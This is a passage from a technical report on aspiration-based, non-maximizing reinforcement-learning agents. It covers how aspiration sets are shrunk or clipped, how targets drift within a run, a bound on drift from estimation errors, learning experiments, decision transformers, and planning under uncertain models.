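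The drawback of clipping is that it changes the set's shape. The clipped set for the bus is a hexagon, and each further cut can add up to d + 1 facets. With more than two metrics, the number of corners can grow much faster than that, and the agent has to recompute them each time. Dima and colleagues expect clipping to take more computation than shrinking but haven't analysed it formally. A shrunken set keeps the same number of corners and facets throughout the task, unless it becomes a point.

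Clipping also moves the centre. If the agent cuts off only the high-spending part of a set, the average of the remaining corners usually shifts towards lower spending, and that average becomes the centre for the next decision. Shrinking keeps the traced anchor in the middle, so the step from an action to the next state never changes the centre on average. Clipping leaves a larger set than shrinking does, which leaves less room for the free candidate, so it favours freedom in later decisions over freedom in the current one.

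### Ten steps on a grid

Dima and colleagues illustrate the method with a video of a single episode. The agent starts in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid. In each of ten steps, it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Each square has a two-dimensional value drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the agent receives that value whenever it ends a step there.

The aspiration set is a square in the plane of the two metrics. The video shows the state's reference simplex, the simplices of the five actions, and the shrunken squares that the agent fits into them. It shifts all these shapes by the reward received so far, so a viewer can see where the final return is heading. With the shrinking schedule described above, the square shrinks smoothly to a point inside the original aspiration set.

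One run can show how the sets move and that the calculations work in a concrete case. It can't test a guarantee about averages, because an agent that misses its goal on average may still hit it in a single run by luck.

The description suggests that moves in the grid always succeed. If so, the grid also tests only half of the method, because each action has one possible next state. Tracing then only subtracts the reward, as rescaling does with one metric, and the copy always fits. The harder case, in which several next states have simplices of different shapes, doesn't occur.

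A better test would average returns over many episodes in tasks with random outcomes. Others could build such a test from the team's Python code, which is public as *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024).

### Drift within a run

The rewards received so far plus the centre of the current aspiration set give the return the agent is heading for. Drift is the movement of this point away from the original target. At the end of the task no rewards remain, so the point equals the return the agent actually received.

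In the shopping task, the point starts at (2.75, 1.5). If the agent draws the bus, the point moves to (1.56, 1.82). If the bus then reaches the market, the agent has paid one euro and aims for 3.11 apples for another 1.64 euros, so the point moves to (3.11, 2.64). If the bus is late, the point moves to (0, 1) instead. All three later positions lie outside the original square.

In this task the agent can't avoid drift, because the possible returns of a single trip are (0,0), (3,1), (6,4), (0,1), (3,2) and (6,5), and none of them lies in the square. The agent satisfies the user only over many trips. By contrast, the grid has almost ten million action sequences with a large variety of returns, so the agent can come much closer to its target in a single run.

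Once the aspiration set has shrunk to a point, its movements average to zero at every step, whatever happened before. The expected square of the total movement is therefore the sum of the expected squares of the individual movements. For example, ten movements with a typical size of half an apple lead to a typical deviation of 1.6 apples, even if the average return is exactly right. A simple way to reduce this drift is to prefer actions whose action-aspirations lie close to the current state-aspiration. This method ignores later steps, so a designer who cares about the variation of the final return would do better to use the recursive variance calculation.

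While the set still has some width, the average centre can also shift. With the bus as the free candidate and no size limit, the average centre after the decision is 2.70 apples instead of 2.75. The guarantee allows this as long as the overall average stays inside the original set, so an agent that repeatedly favours actions on the same side can end up close to an edge.

### How a satisficer loses its upper edge

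As with a single metric, an agent that starts as a satisficer can lose the option of maximizing, because the copy around the anchor may not reach the edge of the next state's simplex.

Suppose the agent has taken the bus and accepts any average of at least two apples, whatever it spends. Its action-aspiration is then a smaller triangle inside the bus triangle, with corners (2, 2), (2, 2.33) and (3, 3). The policy of always buying a large pack on arrival gives the corner (3, 3).

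The average of the corners is (2.33, 2.44), which the tracing map sends to (4.67, 2.89) at the market. The shifted copy of the aspiration set centered on this point has corners (4.33, 2.44), (4.33, 2.78) and (5.33, 3.44), and it fits without shrinking. The agent may therefore average at most 5.33 apples at the market and can no longer buy a large pack every time.

The agent loses the upper edge here because the range is wider at the market than for the bus trip as a whole, which sometimes ends without apples. In a task without randomness, the next state's simplex has the same shape as the action's, so the copied set still reaches the edge, and the agent loses it only if the shrinking schedule pulls the set inwards.

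Quantilization, which gives every feasible expected return above some threshold a positive probability, is therefore not a special case of the algorithm. A designer can get this behaviour with one metric by tracing both ends of the interval, but tracing the whole set with several metrics can break the guarantee, as in the example of the apple and pear stalls.

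## What happens when feasibility is misjudged

An agent that passes a target from step to step relies on estimates of what it can still achieve, and these estimates can be wrong. The planner may have a wrong model of the task, such as a wrong probability that the bus reaches the market. It may have the right model but inaccurate values, because it stopped value iteration too early or learned from too little experience. Or its values may be accurate but the reference simplex leaves out much of the feasible set.

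### Two days of apples

Suppose an agent can harvest any whole number of apples from 0 to 6 on each of two days. Nothing is random, so it can reach any total from 0 to 12.

If the user wants 6 apples and the agent wrongly believes that day two allows only 3, it thinks it must take at least 3 on day one. It still ends with 6, but it has ruled out three of its seven options for day one, including resting. If the user wants 10, the agent wrongly rejects the goal because it believes the maximum total is 9.

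Now suppose the user wants 10 apples and the agent believes it can collect up to 9 on day two. The agent may then take only 1 apple on day one. On day two it finds that it can add only 6, so it ends with 7. The mistake would have done no harm if the agent had taken at least 4 apples on day one.

Underestimating the range therefore leaves the agent less freedom, while overestimating it can make the agent miss its goal. The same holds at the lower end. If the user wants 2 apples and the agent wrongly believes it can give away up to 3 on day two, it may take 5 on day one and end with 5. An agent with a target needs to know the lower end of its range, unlike a maximizing agent.

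Underestimates become more dangerous if the agent pursues a goal it considers out of reach. In Dumas's algorithm, an agent whose target lies above the estimated values of all its actions takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are low enough, the agent behaves like a maximizer, even when the user asked for something moderate. Overestimates can also lead to extremes, since the agent that left nine apples for day two had to harvest as many as it could.

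### Errors that shift the average and errors that don't

As explained earlier, a reference simplex that is too small only costs the agent options, provided that the values at its corners are correct.

A wrong model can make some targets look easier to reach than they are and others harder. In the version of the shopping task with the farm, suppose the planner believes the bus is equally likely to reach the market and the farm, but the bus reaches the market only 40 per cent of the time. The planner then thinks an agent on the bus can average three apples for three euros, but an agent averaging three apples can spend at most 2.75 euros on average. The planner also thinks an average of 2.4 apples for 1.6 euros is impossible by bus, but the agent can achieve it by buying only at the farm.

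If the planner's model is wrong but its values fit that model perfectly, rechecking the calculations won't reveal the mistake. The planner can find it only by comparing its predictions with what actually happens. If the model is right and the values are wrong, the planner can find the error without acting, by checking whether the values satisfy the Bellman equations.

### A bound on the drift

The following bound is original to this report. It extends the proof that traced targets average to the original target. That proof requires exact values.

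Let V̂ᵢ(s) and Q̂ᵢ(s,a) be the agent's estimates for reference policy πᵢ, and let T and f be the true transition probabilities and changes in the metrics. The Bellman error is the amount by which the estimates miss the Bellman equation:

δᵢ(s,a) = Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + V̂ᵢ(s′)) − Q̂ᵢ(s,a).

Suppose that the length of this vector never exceeds ε. Suppose also that the estimates are zero in terminal states, that V̂ᵢ(s) = Q̂ᵢ(s, πᵢ(s)), and that the original target c₀ lies in the simplex spanned by the estimates for the initial state.

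An agent that has chosen action a holds a target c = Σᵢ λᵢQ̂ᵢ(s,a), with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the next state s′, its target is Σᵢ λᵢV̂ᵢ(s′). The average of the immediate change plus the new target is

Σ_{s′} T(s,a)(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + Σᵢ λᵢV̂ᵢ(s′)) = c + Σᵢ λᵢδᵢ(s,a).

The last term is a weighted average of vectors of length at most ε, so its length is also at most ε. Choosing an action adds no error, because the agent sets the probabilities itself and can make the action targets average exactly to the state's target.

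The rewards received so far plus the current target therefore move by at most ε per step on average. This sum starts at c₀ and ends at the actual return τ, so in a task with at most H steps

‖E[τ] − c₀‖ ≤ εH.

If the agent starts with an aspiration set instead of a point, its expected return lies at most εH outside the set, by the same argument. With a discount factor γ, the bound is ε/(1 − γ), however long the task lasts.

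The bus example shows how a wrong model affects the bound. With a target of two apples, the agent takes the bus and plans to average four at the market, two thirds of the maximum. It expects that always buying a large pack on arrival would average 3 apples, but if the bus arrives only 40 per cent of the time, the true average is 2.4. The maximizing policy therefore has a Bellman error of −0.6, and the minimizing policy has an error of zero. The maximizing policy has a weight of two thirds, so the agent falls 0.4 short of its target and averages 1.6 apples. In general, the Bellman error from wrong probabilities is at most the amount of misplaced probability times the spread of values over the next states, here 0.1 · 6 = 0.6.

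In the two-day example, the agent makes no error on day one and an error of 3 on day two, when it values taking six apples at nine. Its shortfall is also 3.

Small errors can add up to the full bound if they are all in the same direction. Suppose an agent harvests for ten days and gets 0.1 apples more each day than its model predicts. With rescaling, it ignores the surplus every day and ends one apple above its target. With the hard update, it subtracts what it actually received, so it corrects each surplus the next day and ends only 0.1 apples too high.

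### Learning the ranges by trial and error

The bound matters most for agents that learn their values from experience, because their estimates start out wrong. The main experiments on this date from 2023 and use a single metric. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes them as work from a final-year bachelor's internship at the Potsdam Institute.

Dumas adapted Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate for every action in every state. After each step, the agent moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state. DQN, the deep version, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Dumas's agents learned three estimates per action: the expected return of their own behaviour, and an upper and a lower bound for rescaling.

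| Environment | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bandit | choose one of several options for a fixed number of rounds | a fixed amount per option plus random noise |
| Boat racing | move around a small grid | 3 for crossing an arrow tile in its direction, −1 for any other move |
| Empty grid | reach a goal square in the far corner | between 0.1 and 1 on arrival, more for fewer steps; otherwise 0 |

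Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy returns 1. Unless noted otherwise, each plotted result averages ten training runs with a hundred test episodes each. To compare update rules, he trained agents for ten targets and measured the root-mean-square difference between the targets and the average returns. For comparison, if the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that always maximizes its return has an error of about 0.58, and one that always returns 0.5 has an error of about 0.29.

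Rescaling was unstable. Early in training, the estimates were far too low, so the agents misjudged what was feasible and chose poor actions. As they explored less, they kept choosing those actions and missed their targets.

In the bandit task, low estimates also made the agent lower its own target. If it aims for 4 but values its best action at only 1, rescaling bases the next target on the 1 and forgets the other 3. Dumas therefore added the missing amount to the next target:

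new target = (old target − Q̂(s,a))/γ + rescaled target.

This stopped the agents from giving up on their targets, but every action now seemed to fall short. Whatever the target, they began each episode by choosing the highest-reward options and overshot. Later in training, they learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode, which eventually brought the average return close to the target. The agent then has the right average but behaves like a maximizer for part of the episode and a minimizer for the rest, similar to the agent that harvested its fourteen apples in the first three days of the week.

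Dumas then used a parameter ρ to mix the two update rules, with ρ = 0 giving the hard update and ρ = 1 giving rescaling. Small values of ρ worked best. He also tried smoothing the target's relative position from one step to the next, which had less predictable effects.

In a later version, he trained the upper and lower bounds separately, before giving the agent any target. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and boat racing tasks, the policies behind the two bounds had stopped changing, but their estimated values were still too low, and rescaling did worse than the hard update. After a million steps, rescaling had caught up with the hard update, whose performance hadn't changed. So rescaling can work with learned values, but here it took up to ten times as much training as finding the policies.

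This version performed poorly on the empty grid. Dumas suggests an explanation but did not test it. The lower-bound policy mostly learned to stay in the top-left corner, while the upper-bound policy headed for the goal, so the two learned about different parts of the grid. An agent that needs both bounds in the same state may then have a good estimate of only one. However, ordinary DQN was also unstable in this environment, and Dumas had no time to tune it, so the failure may have little to do with aspirations.

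The tests also favoured the hard update. Rescaling has an advantage when chance leads to states with different feasible ranges, as in the example where the hard update averages 12.5 instead of 10. As Dumas describes the three environments, their only randomness is noise in the bandit's rewards, which doesn't affect the next state. The experiments therefore show that rescaling is sensitive to errors, but not whether it is worth using in random environments.

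### Why a maximizer can work with worse estimates

A maximizing agent only needs to know which action is best. If two actions are worth 3 and 6 apples but the agent estimates 1 and 2, it still picks the right one. An agent that aims for an average of 4 should choose the better action a third of the time. With these estimates, both actions appear to fall short, so it always takes the better one and gets 6.

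Rescaling is even more demanding, because it compares the ranges of an action and of the next state, and the agent may have learned one better than the other. In the two-day task, suppose the agent knows that day two allows up to 6 apples, but still believes that taking nothing on day one allows a total of only 3. If its target is 2 apples and it takes nothing on day one, the target is two thirds of the way up the action's range. Rescaling then sets the day-two target two thirds of the way up that day's range, at 4 apples, so the agent ends with twice what the user wanted. With the estimates reversed, 6 for the action and 3 for day two, it would aim for 1.

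If both estimates were equally wrong, the relative position would carry over correctly. This is unlikely in Q-learning, because information about rewards spreads backwards from the steps where the agent receives them, so estimates for earlier steps lag behind.

The hard update doesn't use the ranges to set the new target, so an agent with low estimates can still succeed if it can undo the overshoot. In the boat race, it can do this by wasting moves, each of which lowers its return by 1. In the two-day task, it can't lose apples, so an agent that wants 4 and takes 6 on day one has already failed.

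### Later work on learned aspirations

No replication or direct extension of these experiments seems to have appeared. SatisfIA's project page lists volunteers who work on deep reinforcement learning but gives no learning results. The project's series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, covers the formal framework, safety criteria and complexity. Dima and colleagues remark that learning looks workable with one metric, based on preliminary experiments that they don't describe in detail. Their view is more optimistic than that of the internship report, which found the method too unstable to replace maximizing algorithms.

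The closest later method is RS², from *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024). An RS² agent compares its expected return with an aspiration level and adjusts how widely it explores based on the gap. The suggested uses are power control and inventory management, where supply has to stay above a threshold. Because these goals are one-sided and the method uses the aspiration level to steer exploration, its results don't show whether an agent can hit a moderate average by rescaling.

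### Asking a network for a return

More evidence comes from policies that take a requested return as input, such as decision transformers. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the request, which is a hard update. But unlike Dumas's agents, a decision transformer has no estimate of its feasible range, so it can't clip a request that is too high. If the best possible return is 6 and the user asks for 10, the network keeps receiving requests it never saw in training.

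*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training does not determine how the policy behaves in this case. It also reports that a much smaller network without the transformer performs as well on most of a standard set of simulated walking-robot tasks. This suggests that most of the performance comes from giving the network the request as input, and that other networks with the same input would have the same problem.

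In random environments, a recorded run's return may also be due to luck. According to the survey, a policy trained this way is optimal only if the environment is nearly deterministic or the request matches what an optimal policy would achieve.

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) extends the idea to several metrics by training one network to choose actions given the state, the desired return vector and the number of steps left. The agent collects its own training runs. To find better ones, it picks a recorded return that no other recorded return dominates, raises one component, and tries to achieve the new return. The increase is at most one standard deviation of that component among the undominated returns, which is meant to keep the requested returns achievable.

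This limit makes large overreach unlikely but does not rule it out. In the shopping task, the undominated returns are no apples for free, three for one euro and six for four euros. The standard deviation of the number of apples is about 2.4, so the agent may ask for eight apples for four euros. During training, such a request only wastes an episode, but a user who makes it after training gets no warning that it is infeasible.

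Chance causes a more lasting problem, because the training data contain the returns of single runs. Suppose the market also sells a one-euro lottery ticket that wins ten apples one time in ten. The agent records a winning run as ten apples for one euro, which dominates the return of either pack. It therefore learns to buy a ticket when this return is its target, but a ticket yields only one apple on average. In the paper's tests, the networks found all ten points of the front in a treasure-hunting game, and the method also worked with up to nine objectives. But in both environments, as described, moves have no random outcomes.

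In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) study a decision transformer that takes a target reward and a target safety cost. They plot the policy's average cost against the target cost. Depending on the task, the average cost exceeds the target, stays far below it, or does both at different target levels.

Part of the reason may be that the two requests can't both be met at once. The usual practice is to ask for the highest reward in the data and the highest cost the user allows. Each value may be achievable separately, but the pair can lie outside the feasible set.

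Wachi and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the gap between request and result consists of a small bias and a random part proportional to H²/√n, where H is the length of the task and n is the number of recorded runs. If nothing else changes, a task that is twice as long needs sixteen times as many runs for the same accuracy. The theorem assumes that transitions are nearly deterministic, which is false in a random environment, and that the data cover the requested pair, which is false when the request is infeasible.

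Their remedy is to adjust the request based on measured results. Starting from a request known to be safe, the program tries others, fits a statistical model of the resulting rewards and costs, and chooses only requests whose cautious upper cost estimate is below the limit. With high probability, every request it tries keeps the average cost within the limit. In tests on nine simulated robot tasks, this was the only method of seven that stayed within the limit on all of them. The ordinary version exceeded it on two, in one case by a factor of 2.2. On that task, the new method used 77 per cent of the allowed cost and earned a reward of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary version.

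This guarantee covers an upper limit, not a target. On one task, the new method incurred almost no cost, which is fine for a safety limit but would be a failure if the user wanted a particular average cost. In principle, one could use the same statistical model to choose a request whose predicted result lies well inside an aspiration set.

Work from 2026 suggests that these problems remain. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) attributes failures in long episodes to the agent's own history. After enough steps, the network has to act on a sequence of events unlike any in its training data, even if training went well. The paper proposes using only the parts of the recent history that pass a reliability test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns that errors can accumulate during use even when the network predicts recorded actions accurately, and that decision transformers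 offer no hard safety guarantees. Decision transformers learn to predict actions rather than to satisfy a Bellman equation, so the drift bound can't be applied to them directly.

*Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (2026) tests whether changing the request improves recommendations in recorded data, and finds no evidence that it does. The test scores only actions that occur in the log and never runs the policy, so it can't show that changing the request would fail in use. The paper notes that even where the network's choices change with the request, someone still has to check whether the reward improves.

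When success is well defined, imitating successful runs is more likely to have the opposite weakness of being too cautious. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* shows that imitation then improves cautiously on the recorded behaviour, and can be too cautious if actions have little influence on success. Suppose an agent chose two actions equally often, and they succeeded 50 and 52 per cent of the time. Imitating the successes raises the share of the better action only from 50 to 51 per cent.

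### Margins against drift

The margin from the earlier proof keeps a target far enough inside the feasible set that estimation errors don't make the target infeasible. Because of the drift bound, we also need a margin between the target and the edge of what the user accepts. If the agent harvests for 30 days and its Bellman error is at most 0.05 apples, the average can drift by up to 1.5 apples. A user who accepts anything within 1.5 apples of the target will still find the average acceptable.

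To estimate ε, the agent can add the reward to the estimated value of the next state, subtract the estimated value of the action, and record the difference. A single difference may reflect chance, but the average over many visits approaches the Bellman error. The agent has to do this separately for each reference policy. Because the rewards and next states come from the real environment, the test also detects a wrong model. It can't detect errors in the estimates for actions that the agent never tries.

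A margin at later steps helps too. The agent that wanted 10 apples failed because it left exactly as much for day two as it thought possible. If it leaves at most 6 apples for day two, 3 below its estimated maximum of 9, it has to take at least 4 on day one and reaches its goal. Larger margins rule out more actions, so protecting against overestimates reduces the agent's freedom, just as underestimating its range does.

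### Correcting errors along the way

New evidence lets an agent improve its estimates, but this helps only if the evidence arrives while the agent can still change course. In the two-day example, the agent discovers the true limit on day two, when it is too late.

In a repeated task, the agent can use what it learns from earlier runs in later ones. If the bus reaches the market on 8 of the first 20 trips, the agent can estimate the probability at 40 per cent and aim for five apples at the market instead of four. But if the true probability is 50 per cent, this correction makes the agent average 2.5 apples instead of 2. With 20 trips, the standard error of the estimate is about 11 percentage points, so a result of 40 per cent is weak evidence against 50. With 400 trips, the standard error is about 2.5 points.

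Mixing in the hard update lets the agent correct itself within a single run. In the undiscounted case, Dumas's mixed rule sets the new target to

old target − (1 − ρ) · reward − ρ · (Q̂(s,a) − rescaled target).

With this rule, the average Bellman error contributes to the drift only with weight ρ, because the hard part subtracts the actual reward and is always consistent. So the bound falls from εH to ρεH as long as all targets remain feasible. This fits Dumas's finding that small values of ρ worked best when the estimates were poor.

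However, the new targets may be infeasible even with perfect estimates. In the example where the hard update averages 12.5 instead of 10, setting ρ = 1/2 gives targets of −2.5 and 6.5 on the two branches. The agent can't reach −2.5, so it ends with 15 on one branch and 7.5 on the other, for an average of 11.25. The best value of ρ thus depends on whether bad estimates or random outcomes cause more trouble. A sensible schedule would start close to the hard update and move towards rescaling as the estimates improve, but Dumas's report contains no test of this.

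### Planning for a range of models

If the planner knows roughly how wrong its model may be, it can plan for every model within that range. Suppose the bus arrives with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent, and the user accepts an average of 1.5 to 2.5 apples. An agent that always takes the bus and averages four apples at the market gets an overall average between 1.6 and 2.4, so it satisfies the user wherever the true probability lies in that range.

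If the probability can be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent and the agent always takes the bus, no target at the market will keep the expected number of apples between 1.5 and 2.5. The agent would have to average at least 5 apples there to guarantee 1.5, but at most 3.57 to stay below 2.5. It can still take the bus on up to 62.5 per cent of its trips if it aims for four apples when it takes the bus and two when it walks.

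The two inclusions for passing on aspiration sets need only one change. Let P be the set of transition probabilities that the planner considers possible for action a in state s. The sets for the next states must satisfy

Σ_{s′} T(s′) · (f(s,a,s′) + E_{s′}) ⊆ Eₐ for every T in P.

The planner can check this one facet at a time. For a facet u·x ≤ b of Eₐ, it needs

max_{T∈P} Σ_{s′} T(s′) · (u·f(s,a,s′) + h(s′)) ≤ b,

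where h(s′) is the largest value of u·x over the points x in E_{s′}. If P consists of an interval for each probability, the maximum is easy to find. The planner gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the rest to the states with the highest values in brackets, up to their limits.

Suitable sets are harder to find than with a known model, because feasibility is no longer a property of single points. If the bus arrives with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent, the agent can guarantee an average between 1.5 and 2.5 apples by always taking it, but can't guarantee any exact average except zero. The planner therefore can't compute one polytope of guaranteed averages and look for an overlap with the aspiration set. One-sided goals are simpler. To guarantee as many apples as possible by bus, the planner assumes the lowest arrival probability, which gives 2.4. Storm's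 worst-case result for the orchard game is also for a one-sided goal.

Policies with the same expected returns in one model can also have different expected returns in another. In the earlier example, an agent tossed a coin to choose between walking for a small pack and taking the bus for a large one, and a memoryless policy achieved the same average of three apples for two euros. If the bus arrives 40 per cent of the time, the coin toss gives 2.7 apples for 1.8 euros, and the memoryless policy gives 2.8 for 1.9. When the model is uncertain, a planner therefore needs a separate argument for considering only memoryless policies.

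Working backwards with the worst case at every step can be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent takes the bus twice, and gets an apple if the first bus arrives and another if the second one doesn't. If both buses have the same arrival probability, the agent averages exactly one apple, whatever that probability is. But a planner that picks the worst probability separately for each trip computes a range of 0.8 to 1.2 apples, and would reject a target of exactly one. In a long task, this artificial uncertainty adds up as drift does, so the planner may reject goals that the agent could meet under every model the planner considers possible.
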